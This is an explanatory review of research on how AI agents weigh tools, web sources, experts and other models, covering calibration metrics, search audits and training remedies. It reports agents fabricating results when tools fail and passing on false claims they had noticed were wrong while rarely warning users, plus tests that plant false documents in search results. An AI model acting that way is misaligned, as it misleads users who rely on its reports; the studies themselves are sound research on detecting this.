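The third tool was another language model that summarized documents for the agent. Agents passed on a false claim from its summaries 40% of the time. In a separate test with questions about long documents, they adopted the false answer 95% of the time. An agent that can't see the document has little choice but to trust the summary, so these errors reflect the risk of delegating the reading more than poor judgment.

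In many of these cases, the agent seems to have noticed that something was wrong. When two Qwen models accepted the code executor's wrong number, they mentioned a problem in their reasoning in 88% to 96% of runs and stated the correct value in 64% to 73%. But across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted false content warned the user. Without Muse Glimmer, which gave most of the warnings, the rate was 1.5%.

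Other experiments suggest that greater ability doesn't remove the problem. In *When the Tool Decides* (2026), agents could consult a graph neural network, a program trained to make predictions from linked data. They adopted its output wholesale, and stronger models did so more completely, even when they could have done better without it. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that persistently misleading tool results can leave an agent worse off than no results. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents sometimes make up a result when a tool returns an error message, even though an open failure is safer in principle than a misleading result.

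### Does a claim gain weight as a tool result?

If agents trust tools this much, they might believe a claim more just because a tool returned it. Yang and colleagues presented the same false content to six models as a tool result, as information from the user and as background text. For web search, the models adopted it at similar rates of 75%, 77% and 83%. For the code executor, where the false content was a wrong number, the rates were 40%, 2% and 4%. However, only the tool version told the agent to use the executor, which may explain part of the difference.

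Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, studied this question with one model, Claude Opus 5. The concern is that an agent may save an unchecked guess in its memory store and later retrieve it as a record that looks like an official lookup result, though nobody has verified it.

In each trial, the model had to give the color code assigned to an invented item, or abstain. The conversation contained a wrong code, either in a record that a tool had returned or in an earlier statement on the model's own side of the conversation. In the last of three studies, Bronder replaced that statement with a plain-text record. The opening message announced this record and the tool's record, and told the model to inspect both. The table shows how often the model gave the wrong code.

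| Study (August 2026) | Assistant's earlier statement | Tool result | Plain text announced in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 9 | 0 of 22 | 14 of 24 | Not tested |
| August 13 | 0 of 24 | 7 of 24 | Not tested |
| August 14 | Not tested | 57 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

A false claim doesn't have to come from a tool for the model to accept it. In the last study, the model accepted false claims nearly 100% of the time, whether they came in a tool result or in plain text that the task presented as a record to consult. Rates that high leave almost no room for a difference to appear, so the study doesn't prove that the two carry equal weight. Tool results were more persuasive in the first two studies, possibly because the instructions asked the model to retrieve a record and only the tool result fit that request.

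Labeling the record as unchecked made the model abstain more often but did not protect it from false records. On August 9, Bronder also tested a tool result whose extra fields included the word "unchecked" and a notice that retrieval is not verification. When the record was false, the model still gave the wrong code in 15 of 24 trials. When the record was correct, it used the code in only 3 of 12 trials, compared with 11 of 12 without the extra fields.

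An independent check worked much better. In a separate run of 144 conversations, the model could call a tool that looked up the true code. It did so every time, and every final answer was correct, including those in the 96 conversations that contained a wrong code. This is encouraging, but the tool was free to use and always right. Real checking tools can also fail to check what matters. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case where Gemini 3 Flash treated a tool's approval of some evidence as conclusive, although the tool did not assess whether the locations in the evidence were physically plausible.

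Bronder's results come from one model and one synthetic task with three possible codes, and the rate for tool results halved within four days for unknown reasons. The model also had no evidence that the planted code was wrong, so it may have just been following the task when it gave that code. The experiments are better evidence about how to test agents' trust in tools than about how much agents trust them.

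### People, experts and other models

Sometimes a person and another AI system disagree. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, asked four models yes-or-no questions and told them that a group of friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. That answer was right half the time for each kind of group. The table shows how often the models followed a group of nine that was wrong.

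| Kind of question | Nine experts | Nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a passage | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Reasoning in several steps | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgment | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Friends influenced the models about as much as other language models did, so the models were responding to expertise and not simply to people. Expertise also mattered when one person and one language model gave opposite answers. The models seldom changed their original answer, but when they did, they sided with a human expert over the other language model 81% to 95% of the time. When the person was a friend, they did so only 28% to 40% of the time.

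Giving experts more weight is reasonable, and nine experts who agree would normally be strong evidence. In this experiment the experts were no more accurate than chance, but the models didn't have that information. The reading results are the most worrying, because the model had the passage and could have checked the answer against it. Giving less weight to nine language models also makes sense if they learned from much the same text, since they may share the same errors.

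*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) tested older models, including GPT-3.5-turbo and versions of Llama 3 and Claude 3. Asked directly, they rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. But when they were shown how well each had performed and had to choose one for a task, they tended to choose the algorithm. This tendency was weakest for predicting heart disease, where they still chose the algorithm 52.8% of the time and the human 34.6%. If a hospital asked such a model about pharmacists and dosing software, it could easily rate the pharmacists as more trustworthy but follow the software when the two disagreed.

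## How can we test whether an agent's trust matches a source's reliability?

An agent that accepts 40 mg from a drug label over 60 mg from an old web page shows which source it trusts more, but not whether it trusts either as much as it should. To find that out, a tester needs to measure how much the agent trusts each source and how often that source is right. Source calibration is how closely the two match.

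Suppose a tester collects claims about drug doses from three sources and asks the agent how likely each claim is to be true. A pharmacist then checks the claims. With made-up numbers, the results might look like this:

| Source | Agent's average probability | Share of claims that are true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-label database | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Health website | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Patient forum | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

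The simplest score is the average gap,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|t_k-r_k\right|$$

where K is the number of sources, t_k is the average probability the agent gives to claims from source k, and r_k is the share of those claims that are true. Here the score is 0.27/3, or 0.09.

Despite this seemingly good result, and although it ranks the three sources correctly, the agent badly underrates the forum. If it accepts only claims that it considers more likely true than false, it will reject everything on the forum, although 65% of it is true. On yes-or-no questions the damage can be greater, because an agent that thinks a source is right only 40% of the time will treat its answer as evidence for the opposite one. With nothing else to go on, the agent would lean toward "no" whenever the forum said "yes". A test should therefore report the gap for each source and whether the agent trusts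 that source too much or too little.

Establishing a small gap requires checking many claims. With 100 checked claims per source, even an agent whose trust exactly matched each source's reliability would score about 0.03 here, because the share of true claims in a sample varies by chance. The forum's gap of 0.25 is much too large to be due to chance, but the database's gap of 0.02 could easily be.

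### Confidence and citations

Researchers more often measure whether an agent's confidence is calibrated, meaning that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. An agent can be perfectly calibrated and still misjudge every source. Suppose it reads the same number of claims from each of two sources, one right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and gives every claim a 70% probability of being true. Overall, 70% of the claims are true, so its confidence is calibrated, but it trusts the first source 20 points too little and the second 20 points too much.

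Citation accuracy is a separate measure of whether the cited page supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models on three checks: whether the link works, whether the page is relevant and whether its facts match the claim. An agent passes all three if it gives the outdated maximum dose of 60 mg for citalopram and cites a web page from 2010. It fails if it gives the correct maximum, 40 mg, but cites a page that doesn't mention the dose.

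### Where the reliability figures come from

The share of a source's claims that are true is usually the harder number to get, so researchers often use a substitute, such as expert ratings. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) studied the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results. They rated the cited websites using PC1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of expert and crowd ratings of news sites. Reuters scores 1.000, the New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407.

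Ratings like these can test whether an agent ranks sources correctly, but not whether it is calibrated. A score of 0.859 doesn't mean that 85.9% of the newspaper's claims are true, so subtracting it from an agent's probability would be meaningless. PC1 also had no score for about 40% of the pages that Google's summaries cited, including pages on the National Football League's own site, which is presumably reliable about football. Different ratings can also disagree. By PC1 and two alternatives, the summaries cited higher-rated websites than the first page of search results did, but a fourth rating showed no significant difference.

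Checklists are another substitute. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used two checklists to score the pages cited in Google's summaries on health questions. The JAMA criteria, named after a medical journal, include named authors, dates, references and disclosure of funding. HONcode, a code for health websites, includes whether the page comes from a qualified author or a recognized institution. Google's answers were very slightly less accurate and complete when the cited pages scored higher on JAMA (a correlation of −0.05), and slightly more so when they scored higher on HONcode (0.10). This evidence is indirect, because a summary can garble a good page, but it gives little reason to treat a checklist as a measure of reliability. A page can easily name its author and show a date but still give the wrong dose.

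Journals are usually rated by a citation index such as the h5-index, which is the largest number h for which a journal has published h articles in the past five years with at least h citations each. A journal that publishes more papers has more chances to raise its index, and a citation counts the same whether the later paper builds on the result or refutes it.

Of these, only a checked track record measures reliability as defined. On a disputed question, though, the checker relies on other sources, whose reliability may also be in doubt. Fact-checkers also tend to pick claims that look doubtful, so a source's record on the claims they check is probably worse than its overall record.

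### What agents say and what they do

A tester can measure an agent's trust by asking the agent about it or by watching which claims the agent accepts, and the two methods can give opposite results. They did in about one in five of Schuster and colleagues' comparisons between invented sources. The models' rankings of sources also agreed more when the researchers asked (0.77, where 1 is complete agreement) than when they watched (0.59). For example, only Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B favored younger people over older ones when facts conflicted, but both favored older people when asked.

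Khan and colleagues made a similar comparison for real news outlets, journals and shops. How closely a model's stated ranking matched the one implied by its choices varied widely across models and kinds of source. When asked, GPT-4.1 mini seemed to prefer outlets with fewer followers, but its choices favored outlets with more. They conclude that an audit has to resemble the conditions in which people will use the model. If a developer only asks a model whether it trusts the FDA more than a forum, the model will probably say yes, but the developer may learn little about how it uses search results.

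An agent's choices are an imperfect measure of trust because they also depend on style, relevance and position in the list. A choice between two sources also shows only which one the agent trusts more. One way to estimate how much it trusts a source is to pair that source with others whose track records the agent can see. If the agent picks the forum's answer half the time over a source that has been right 80% of the time, it is treating the forum as 80% reliable. This works only for agents that use track records, which some of the models in Zhang and colleagues' test did not.

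### Scoring the sources that agents cite

In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade 3,996 web pages that 12 systems returned for 100 questions. With human-graded pages as examples, the model scored each page from 1 to 5 on eight measures. Three concern the content (relevance, factual accuracy and neutrality). The others are freshness, clear ownership, an accountable author, the website's reputation, and a layout that isn't full of ads.

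GPT-5 came first with a weighted score of 89.1 out of 100, followed by Grok 4.1 Fast with 83.4. The other ten systems, including an ordinary Google search at 79.9, scored between 78 and 82. GPT-5 led mainly because it cited authoritative and accurate pages, though they were slightly less relevant than Google's.

These scores reflect the search tool as well as the agent's judgment. In a separate experiment, Jin and colleagues gave the same two tools to a DeepSeek model with and without reasoning:

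| DeepSeek model | With Tavily search | With Gensee search |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 70.1 | 76.0 |
| With reasoning | 75.8 | 74.1 |

Changing the tool raised the score of the model without reasoning by about six points, which is more than the difference between second and last place in the main ranking. In one shopping search, this model simply took the one-sided results that Tavily returned, while the reasoning model noticed what was missing and searched again. (One of the researchers is affiliated with GenseeAI, which makes the better-scoring tool.)

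SourceBench shows which pages end up in an answer, so it measures selection more than trust. An agent could cite a weak page and warn the reader about it, or cite a strong page and ignore its content. Jin and colleagues also report that systems with better sources gave better answers on multi-step questions. That comparison covers only nine systems, and its source scores are averaged over all 100 questions instead of over the multi-step questions.

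### Planting a false document

A more direct way to test trust is to add one false document to an agent's search results and see whether its answers change. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, did this with 15,476 articles on 77 invented websites, so that models couldn't answer from memory. They gave each website a credibility score and wrote true and false articles to fit. They asked 587 questions, each ten times, with and without a false article at the top of the agent's first search results.

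With a false article added, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%. The agents could have kept searching through thousands of other articles, but GPT-5's average number of tool calls rose only from 6.5 to 6.6. People using the same search tool got 98% right without the false article and 93% with it. That was a small sample from one of the four invented worlds, so it mainly shows that the answers could be found.

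The models also stayed highly confident when they were wrong. This shows poor confidence calibration but doesn't measure source calibration, because the researchers asked how sure the agent was of its answer and never how much it trusted each website. Their invented web would suit a test of source calibration well if it included websites of middling credibility. The researchers left these out because models in a pilot study struggled to tell them from good and bad ones, but a calibration test needs them because an agent's trust in them is likely to be furthest off.

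Shah and Ozgur suspect that the agents relied too heavily on whatever came first. But the false article was always first, so their experiment can't separate the effect of its position from that of its content. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) varied the position of misleading material and found that it barely mattered in the systems tested. The average rate at which agents adopted the false conclusion changed by at most 1.7 percentage points.

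*DRNOISE* (2026) tests whether a model will trust a plain false statement over scattered records that support the correct answer. One of its 100 tasks asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate on a given date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document states the answer outright, but two separate sets of records, such as certificate entries and arrival logs, both lead to Brindle Components. The researchers then add a short trade review that falsely names Orison Fabrication. Each figure below is an average of three runs. The last column shows what the researchers call conditional deference, which is the share of tasks the model had solved without the false document on which it switched to the false answer once the document was added.

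| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

Qwen3-32B lost most of its correct answers when shown the false document, but its accuracy fell by only 7 points because it had few correct answers to begin with. Without the last column, that small drop could be mistaken for resistance.

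An agent can adopt the false answer because it never found the records that refute it, or because it found them and believed the review anyway. *DRNOISE* separates these with a simple model. Suppose that refuting the review takes m steps, and that the agent has a probability s of stopping before each one. Even if it always rejects the review once it has the evidence, it gives the false answer with probability

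$$1-(1-s)^m$$

An agent with a 20% chance of stopping before each of five steps has a 67% chance of stopping before it finishes, so a small tendency to stop early can produce a high rate of false answers. Early stopping probably explains only some of the false answers here. Agents that gave the false answer had searched less, but some had already retrieved the decisive records. Those agents are the clearer cases of misplaced trust, because they had evidence against the review and still gave the false answer.

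A low rate of deference doesn't prove good calibration either. The added document in the main test is always false, so an agent that ignored every summary would get a perfect score. In ordinary use, most trade reviews may well be right, and that agent would waste time reconstructing answers it could have read. A fair test would mix true and false summaries in known proportions and check whether the agent's trust followed those proportions. Shao and colleagues came closer to this in their experiment on correlated reports, but they told the models how the reports were related.

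### Audits of AI search

Benchmarks use invented documents or a fixed set of questions, while audits examine products that people use. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, describes a well-known early audit of eight AI search tools by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked it to name the headline, publisher, date and web address. This made 1,600 queries in all. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search showed the original article among its first three results.

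*AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the eight AI search tools it covers were wrong over 60% of the time. Paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than free ones, and some tools made up links or cited copies of an article on other websites. All eight tools are now old. The test measured whether a tool could trace a passage to its publisher, which has little to do with how much the tool trusted that publisher. For example, a tool that cited a licensed copy got the attribution wrong, even if the text was identical to the original.

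Xu and colleagues produced the widely reported estimate that about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries lacks support in the cited pages. Between March 13 and April 21, 2026, they ran 55,393 trending searches and collected 7,583 summaries. They used a language model to split the summaries into 98,020 claims and check each against the pages its summary cited. The model judged 11.0% of the claims unsupported. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted another 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with each other about the remaining 1.4%.

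The true rate may be lower. The researchers couldn't read social media and video pages, and counting every claim those pages might have supported as supported would lower the rate to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts and school closings also counted against Google when the cited page had changed before the researchers read it.

Other audits of the same product found much less support:

| Questions | Claims that a cited page supports |
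|---|---|
| Trending searches | 89% |
| Short factual questions | 67% |
| Health questions | 57% |

The middle figure comes from Oumi, whose checking program Agnoli and colleagues used for the last figure. The program found 47% of cited statements supported, but it was stricter than people were, so Agnoli and colleagues corrected the estimate to 57%, with a margin of about 11 points either way. In one unsupported case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the summary said to keep the child awake, advice that was in none of the cited pages. The three audits used different questions and methods, so the table doesn't show that Google is worse at health. In their own sample, Xu and colleagues found more support on health searches (95%) than on any other subject.

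None of these figures measures how often the summaries are true. In Oumi's results, about a third of all claims were unsupported, but most of those were in summaries that answered the question correctly (29% of all claims, against 4% in summaries that answered incorrectly). Agnoli and colleagues graded the health summaries against criteria that physicians had written, and found no relationship between how well the sources supported a summary and how accurate it was. Summaries with no citations did about as well as the rest. They can't tell why, but the model may write an answer largely from memory and then find pages to go with it. If so, the citations are poor evidence of which sources the model trusted.

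The two academic audits also seem to disagree about the quality of the cited websites. Xu and colleagues found them more credible than the first page of search results, while Agnoli and colleagues found them somewhat worse on four of six criteria, with more commercial health sites and fewer government and academic ones. Much of the disagreement arises because Agnoli and colleagues compared the cited websites with only the top five results. In Xu and colleagues' audit, the cited websites scored 0.110 higher on the PC1 scale than the whole first page, but about the same as the top five results (−0.006) and slightly lower than the top result (−0.037). Both audits measure which sources Google's system selects, but neither tests whether it would trust a good source over a bad one when the two disagree.

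### False claims from governments

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is the audit that comes closest to testing trust. NPR ran it with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news outlets. They took 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery (Russia had shelled it). They put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines in mid-July 2026.

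The chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. They failed less often than ordinary search results, while the AI summaries at the top of search pages failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Bing's debunked fewer than half. The standard for ordinary search was generous, because a search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. One good link counted as a success, even though the reader still had to pick it. That makes the chatbots' lead more impressive, although the experiment had only 30 questions. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links.

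Some answers did weigh the source. When asked how many people in Taiwan had signed a petition for the president's resignation, ChatGPT noted that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that imitated the magazine. Trusting *Le Point* might have been reasonable, so Meta AI's error was in identifying the source rather than in judging its reliability.

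All 15 stories were false, so a chatbot that contradicted every claim would have looked perfect. The result shows resistance to falsehood, but testing calibration would also require checking whether the chatbots accepted true stories from the same state media.

Refusals also complicate such scores. In NewsGuard's 2025 audit, as The Decoder reported, leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier, while their refusals to answer fell from 31% to zero. Among only the questions they answered, the rate rose from about 26% to 35%, so part of the apparent doubling came from answering more. Refusals can also raise a failure rate when they count as failures. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for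 ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. Those refusals left users without a correction, but they don't show that the models believed the claims.

We can infer even less about trust from broader failure rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports an audit by Forum AI in which 90% of chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection. Only about 36% contained a factual error, so most of the 90% failed for another reason.

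NPR did find one direct sign that poor sources mattered. State-aligned sources appeared more often in answers where Claude failed to debunk a story than in those where it succeeded. Claude may have trusted those sources too much, or it may have found little else. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher whom NPR interviewed, found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. To tell the two explanations apart, a tester would have to show Claude the same state-aligned article with and without a reliable report beside it.

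## Can prompts, training or system design correct misplaced trust?

A developer who finds that an agent trusts the wrong sources can change its instructions, its training or the system that feeds it information. The developer first has to decide how the agent should treat its sources. Neutrality, where the source of a claim doesn't affect whether the agent accepts it, is the simplest policy, but it can do more harm than good on factual questions.

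Take the earlier made-up figures, with a drug-label database that is right about a maximum dose 97% of the time and web pages that are right 80% of the time. Suppose the two disagree, exactly one of them is right, and their errors are independent. The chance that the database is the right one is

$$\frac{0.97\times0.20}{0.97\times0.20+0.03\times0.80}\approx0.89$$

An agent that always believes the database gets 89% of these conflicts right, and one that always believes the web page gets 11%. A neutral agent, which picks at random, gets 50%. Neutrality would therefore help the agent that believes the web page but hurt the one that believes the database, because it removes justified preferences along with unjustified ones. A remedy for misplaced trust should instead make agents trust sources according to their reliability. Most of the remedies researchers have tested have a different goal,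 usually because nobody had measured how reliable the sources were.

### Telling the agent not to be biased

Instructions are the easiest remedy to try. In their test with news articles from AllSides, Khan and colleagues told the models not to favor any news source. This barely reduced the models' preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets, and sometimes increased it.

Telling a model what to look for worked better. When the same researchers had GPT-4.1 nano choose among Amazon sellers, it picked the cheapest offer 48% of the time without guidance and 70% when prompted to focus on price. When prompted to focus on delivery time, it picked the fastest seller 69% of the time, up from 54%, but did somewhat worse on price. Unlike an instruction to be unbiased, these prompts give the model a standard it can check against the listing.

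Song and colleagues found a similar contrast between two instructions in shopping searches where the listings left out the price. One was a general disclaimer that the web address had no relation to the product's price. The other was a specific counter-assumption that the shop the model tended to avoid was usually cheap. The table shows how often each model picked the product from its favored shop when both products met the same requirements.

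| Model | No instruction | General disclaimer | Counter-assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96.4% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 87.5% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8% | 67.7% | 51.7% |

The disclaimer had little effect, while the counter-assumption cut the favored shop's share by 7 to 23 percentage points. But the counter-assumption isn't a good correction. Stating the same price for both products had lowered the share by only 4 points for GPT-5.4 nano, so guesses about price explained little of its preference. The counter-assumption lowered it by 17, apparently by giving the model a new reason to pick the other shop. The developer also has to know which shop the model avoids, and the claim about that shop's prices may be false. For Tulu and Llama 3.1, stating the price worked better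 than either instruction.

Warning models about repetition bias reduces it somewhat. Schuster and colleagues told models to identify which sources supported each answer and assess their credibility, adding that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." In the Qwen models, the warning weakened the effect of repeating one user's table more than the effect of a second user agreeing. This difference is appropriate because a second user's agreement is at least some evidence. In most cases, though, the repeated table still changed which source the model favored.

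A rule in a prompt can also overcorrect, as Shao and colleagues' instruction to count each source only once did with the strongest models.

### Giving the agent credibility labels

An agent might do better if the prompt said how far to trust each document. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, tried this with labels of high, medium or low credibility. They computed each label from three things:

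$$\text{credibility}=\min\!\big(\max(R-\lfloor T/\theta\rfloor,\,1),\;S\big)$$

R is the document's relevance to the question and S is the reliability of its source, both on a scale from 1 to 3. T is the document's age, and θ is the age after which it loses a point. Taking the minimum means that relevance can't make up for an unreliable source.

If θ were five years, a highly relevant 2010 page on citalopram from a reputable publisher would lose three points by 2026 and fall to the lowest level. A developer would want this for a drug dose that has changed. But the formula would give the same low label to a 2010 page on the first animal to orbit the Earth, even though age hasn't made that page less accurate.

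One test mixed real news articles with fake ones that language models had written to support a wrong answer. Between half and three-quarters of the articles were fake, and each question had four answer options.

| Model | Articles only | Articles with labels |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 23.1% | 40.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.4% | 31.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 43.0% | 27.9% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to use labels | – | 61.3% |

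Pan and colleagues found that labels in a prompt helped ChatGPT and Mistral considerably but made Llama 2 70B much worse. These results are more mixed than their conclusion that models aren't very sensitive to the labels. Training helped more. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 about 15,000 questions with labeled documents and the right answers, and had it write explanations that referred to both the labels and the content. They then trained small models to produce these explanations.

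The labels in the training data reflected only each document's relevance, but the trained models also made good use of labels that reflected age or source. They had learned to follow a label, whatever it stood for. In the news test, following the labels was always right because every fake article had a low label and every real one had a high label. The training doesn't help an agent judge an unlabeled source or notice an incorrect label.

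These models are old, but newer ones also seem to use information about reliability unevenly. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) tested models on conflicting written summaries, numerical data and tool outputs. The models followed the more recent evidence more consistently than they followed explicit information about which source was reliable. GPT-5.4 also made little use of the track records in Zhang and colleagues' test. A developer who adds each tool's accuracy to its description should therefore test whether the agent's choices change.

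### Training on pairs of answers

Preference training changes the model itself. In the common method that Song and colleagues used, direct preference optimization, it works as follows.

1. Researchers give the model a request with two possible responses, such as choosing product A or choosing product B.
2. They mark one response as better.
3. They compare how likely the model is to give each response with how likely a frozen copy of the original model is to give it.
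4. They adjust the model to make the marked response relatively more likely and the other one less likely.
5. They repeat this over thousands of pairs.

The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is

$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

Here π(y_w) and π(y_l) are the model's probabilities for the better and worse responses, and π₀ is the frozen copy. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how much changes from the copy's probabilities count. Suppose the model initially chooses the better product a third of the time. The model and its copy then give the same probabilities, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the rate to two-thirds and β is 1, the loss falls to 0.22.

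The formula doesn't include the reason the marked response is better, so using anything that helps predict which response is marked lowers the loss, including a shop's name. Song and colleagues tested this by replacing the products' real shop names with new ones. In 5,000 training pairs, the product in the marked response always met the request better, but the researchers varied how often that product carried a particular shop name. After training, the models chose between equally good products. The table shows the range of results for three small models.

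| How often the named source had the better product in training | Invented source chosen | Amazon chosen over a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | about 50% | 53.7–62.7% |
| 50% of pairs | 49.4–51.0% | 49.7–51.9% |
| 80% of pairs | 70.1–75.1% | 78.0–82.5% |
| 20% of pairs | 24.5–28.5% | 17.7–25.3% |

The invented sources had names like "Kelto" and "Varnis", which meant nothing to the models beforehand. A strong preference for one of them can therefore come from training that never rewarded the name itself. Balanced pairs removed nearly all of the models' preference for Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress, but that preference was mild to begin with. The products in the final test were equally good, so these rates don't show how often the name would outweigh a real difference in quality.

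Balanced pairs teach a model that a shop's name carries no information, which was true in the experiment because the researchers had assigned the names themselves. In real use, an agent trained this way would also stop using a shop's name to guess at its returns or delivery, even where the guess was sound. For factual claims, a developer could instead build the pairs from real conflicts between sources, with the correct answer marked. In the opening example, the database would then supply the marked answer in 89% of the pairs. Some pairs would have to show the database being wrong for a visible reason, such as an outdated record, or the model might learn to rely on the name and ignore the date. Song and colleagues did not test this version, which would require someone to check the answers first.

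### Training away the effect of repetition

Schuster and colleagues used a different method, knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. Their "teacher" was Gemma 3 4B, frozen as it was. The "student" was the same model with a small set of adjustable parameters. Both saw conflicts between two tables, once with each table shown a single time and once with one of them repeated. The student's loss has two parts:

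$$\mathcal{L}=0.2\,D\big(f_t(C)\,\|\,f_s(C)\big)+0.8\,D\big(f_t(C)\,\|\,f_s(C_R)\big)$$

C is the prompt without repetition and C_R is the prompt with it. The teacher and student give the two answers probabilities f_t and f_s, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence D measures how far apart these probabilities are. The first part keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's. The second part makes the student answer the prompt with repetition as the teacher answered the one without it.

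Suppose the teacher gives the government's answer a probability of 70% when each table appears once. The student also gives it 70% in that case, but only 40% when the other table appears twice. The first part of the loss is then 0, and the second is 0.8 × 0.184, or about 0.15. The second part reaches 0 only when the student also gives the answer 70% with the repeated table.

The researchers trained the student model on conflicts between newspapers and individuals, then tested it on government agencies and social media users, with a prompt that told it to consider the sources' credibility. Showing an unattributed table twice against a government table shifted the original model's preference by 45.9 points and the trained model's by 9.6, a reduction of 79.2%. The trained model kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government. When the opposing table came from a social media user, the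 effect of repetition fell by 78.3%, and the preference for the government grew from 3.4 points to 9.1.

This is good evidence that training can remove most of the effect of exact copies in a small model, even for types of source it didn't train on. It doesn't show how well the method would work on reworded articles. The researchers point out that a developer could handle their test tables by deleting duplicates, but that real documents are harder to deduplicate and that ignoring who repeated a claim would throw away evidence.

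The method also keeps whatever preferences the teacher had, so it suits a model whose preferences are already reasonable. If the teacher favored patient forums over drug labels, a perfect student would do the same, and more consistently. Schuster and colleagues chose to preserve the teacher's preferences because they think no ranking of sources is right in every context. They consider trust in institutions good in general, but note that lobbyists can capture institutions and that people on the margins are sometimes more credible than official sources.

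### Rewarding better use of sources

A model might also learn which sources to trust without anyone labeling them. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested this using two random strings to represent two sources. Each source stated which famous person a made-up name referred to, for example that "xyz" meant Cleopatra. In the first stage of training, other text about "xyz" matched the statement if it came from the first source and contradicted the statement if it came from the second. In the second stage, both sources made statements about new names, with nothing to confirm or refute them.

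The models absorbed more from the source that had been right before. The effect was small, first became noticeable in a model with a billion parameters, and grew with model size. When that source was nearly always right, the models tended to follow it even where other training text contradicted it. However, on direct questions about what a name meant, the models did better with statements from a third source they hadn't seen before than with those from the reliable one, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

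Ordinary training might therefore give models some justified trust. But this experiment defined reliability by how well a source's statements predicted other text, which isn't the same as being true. A false claim that hundreds of websites copy predicts other text very well. Each page that repeated the old 60 mg limit for citalopram could make a model more likely to trust it.

*SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to address the problem of agents filling gaps in their search results with guesses from memory. For each search, the system also asks the model the same question in a separate context with no other information, then places the remembered answer next to the search results. The model must declare which of the two it is using. It earns a reward for a correct answer, for following the required format, and for an answer that matches the declared source.

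This training cut the share of attempts with reasoning unsupported by the given information from 16.0% in Search-R1, an earlier method, to about 4%. In a model with three billion parameters, accuracy over seven question sets rose to 41.4%, against 38.6% for the best competing method. An agent trained this way can learn when its memory is a better guide than a search. However, the searches covered only a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so the agent didn't have to tell good websites from bad ones. An agent that found 60 mg on an outdated page, declared the page as its source and answered 60 mg would still earn the reward for consistency, though not the one for a correct answer. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) also rewards agents for citing evidence that supports each step of an answer, which again rewards how they use a source rather than the source's quality.

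Kondapalli, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers*, come closer to rewarding quality itself. They trained a small model to send each query to one or more specialized search agents. Part of its reward depends on the documents that come back:

$$R_{\text{content}}=\alpha\cdot\text{relevance}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{trust}$$

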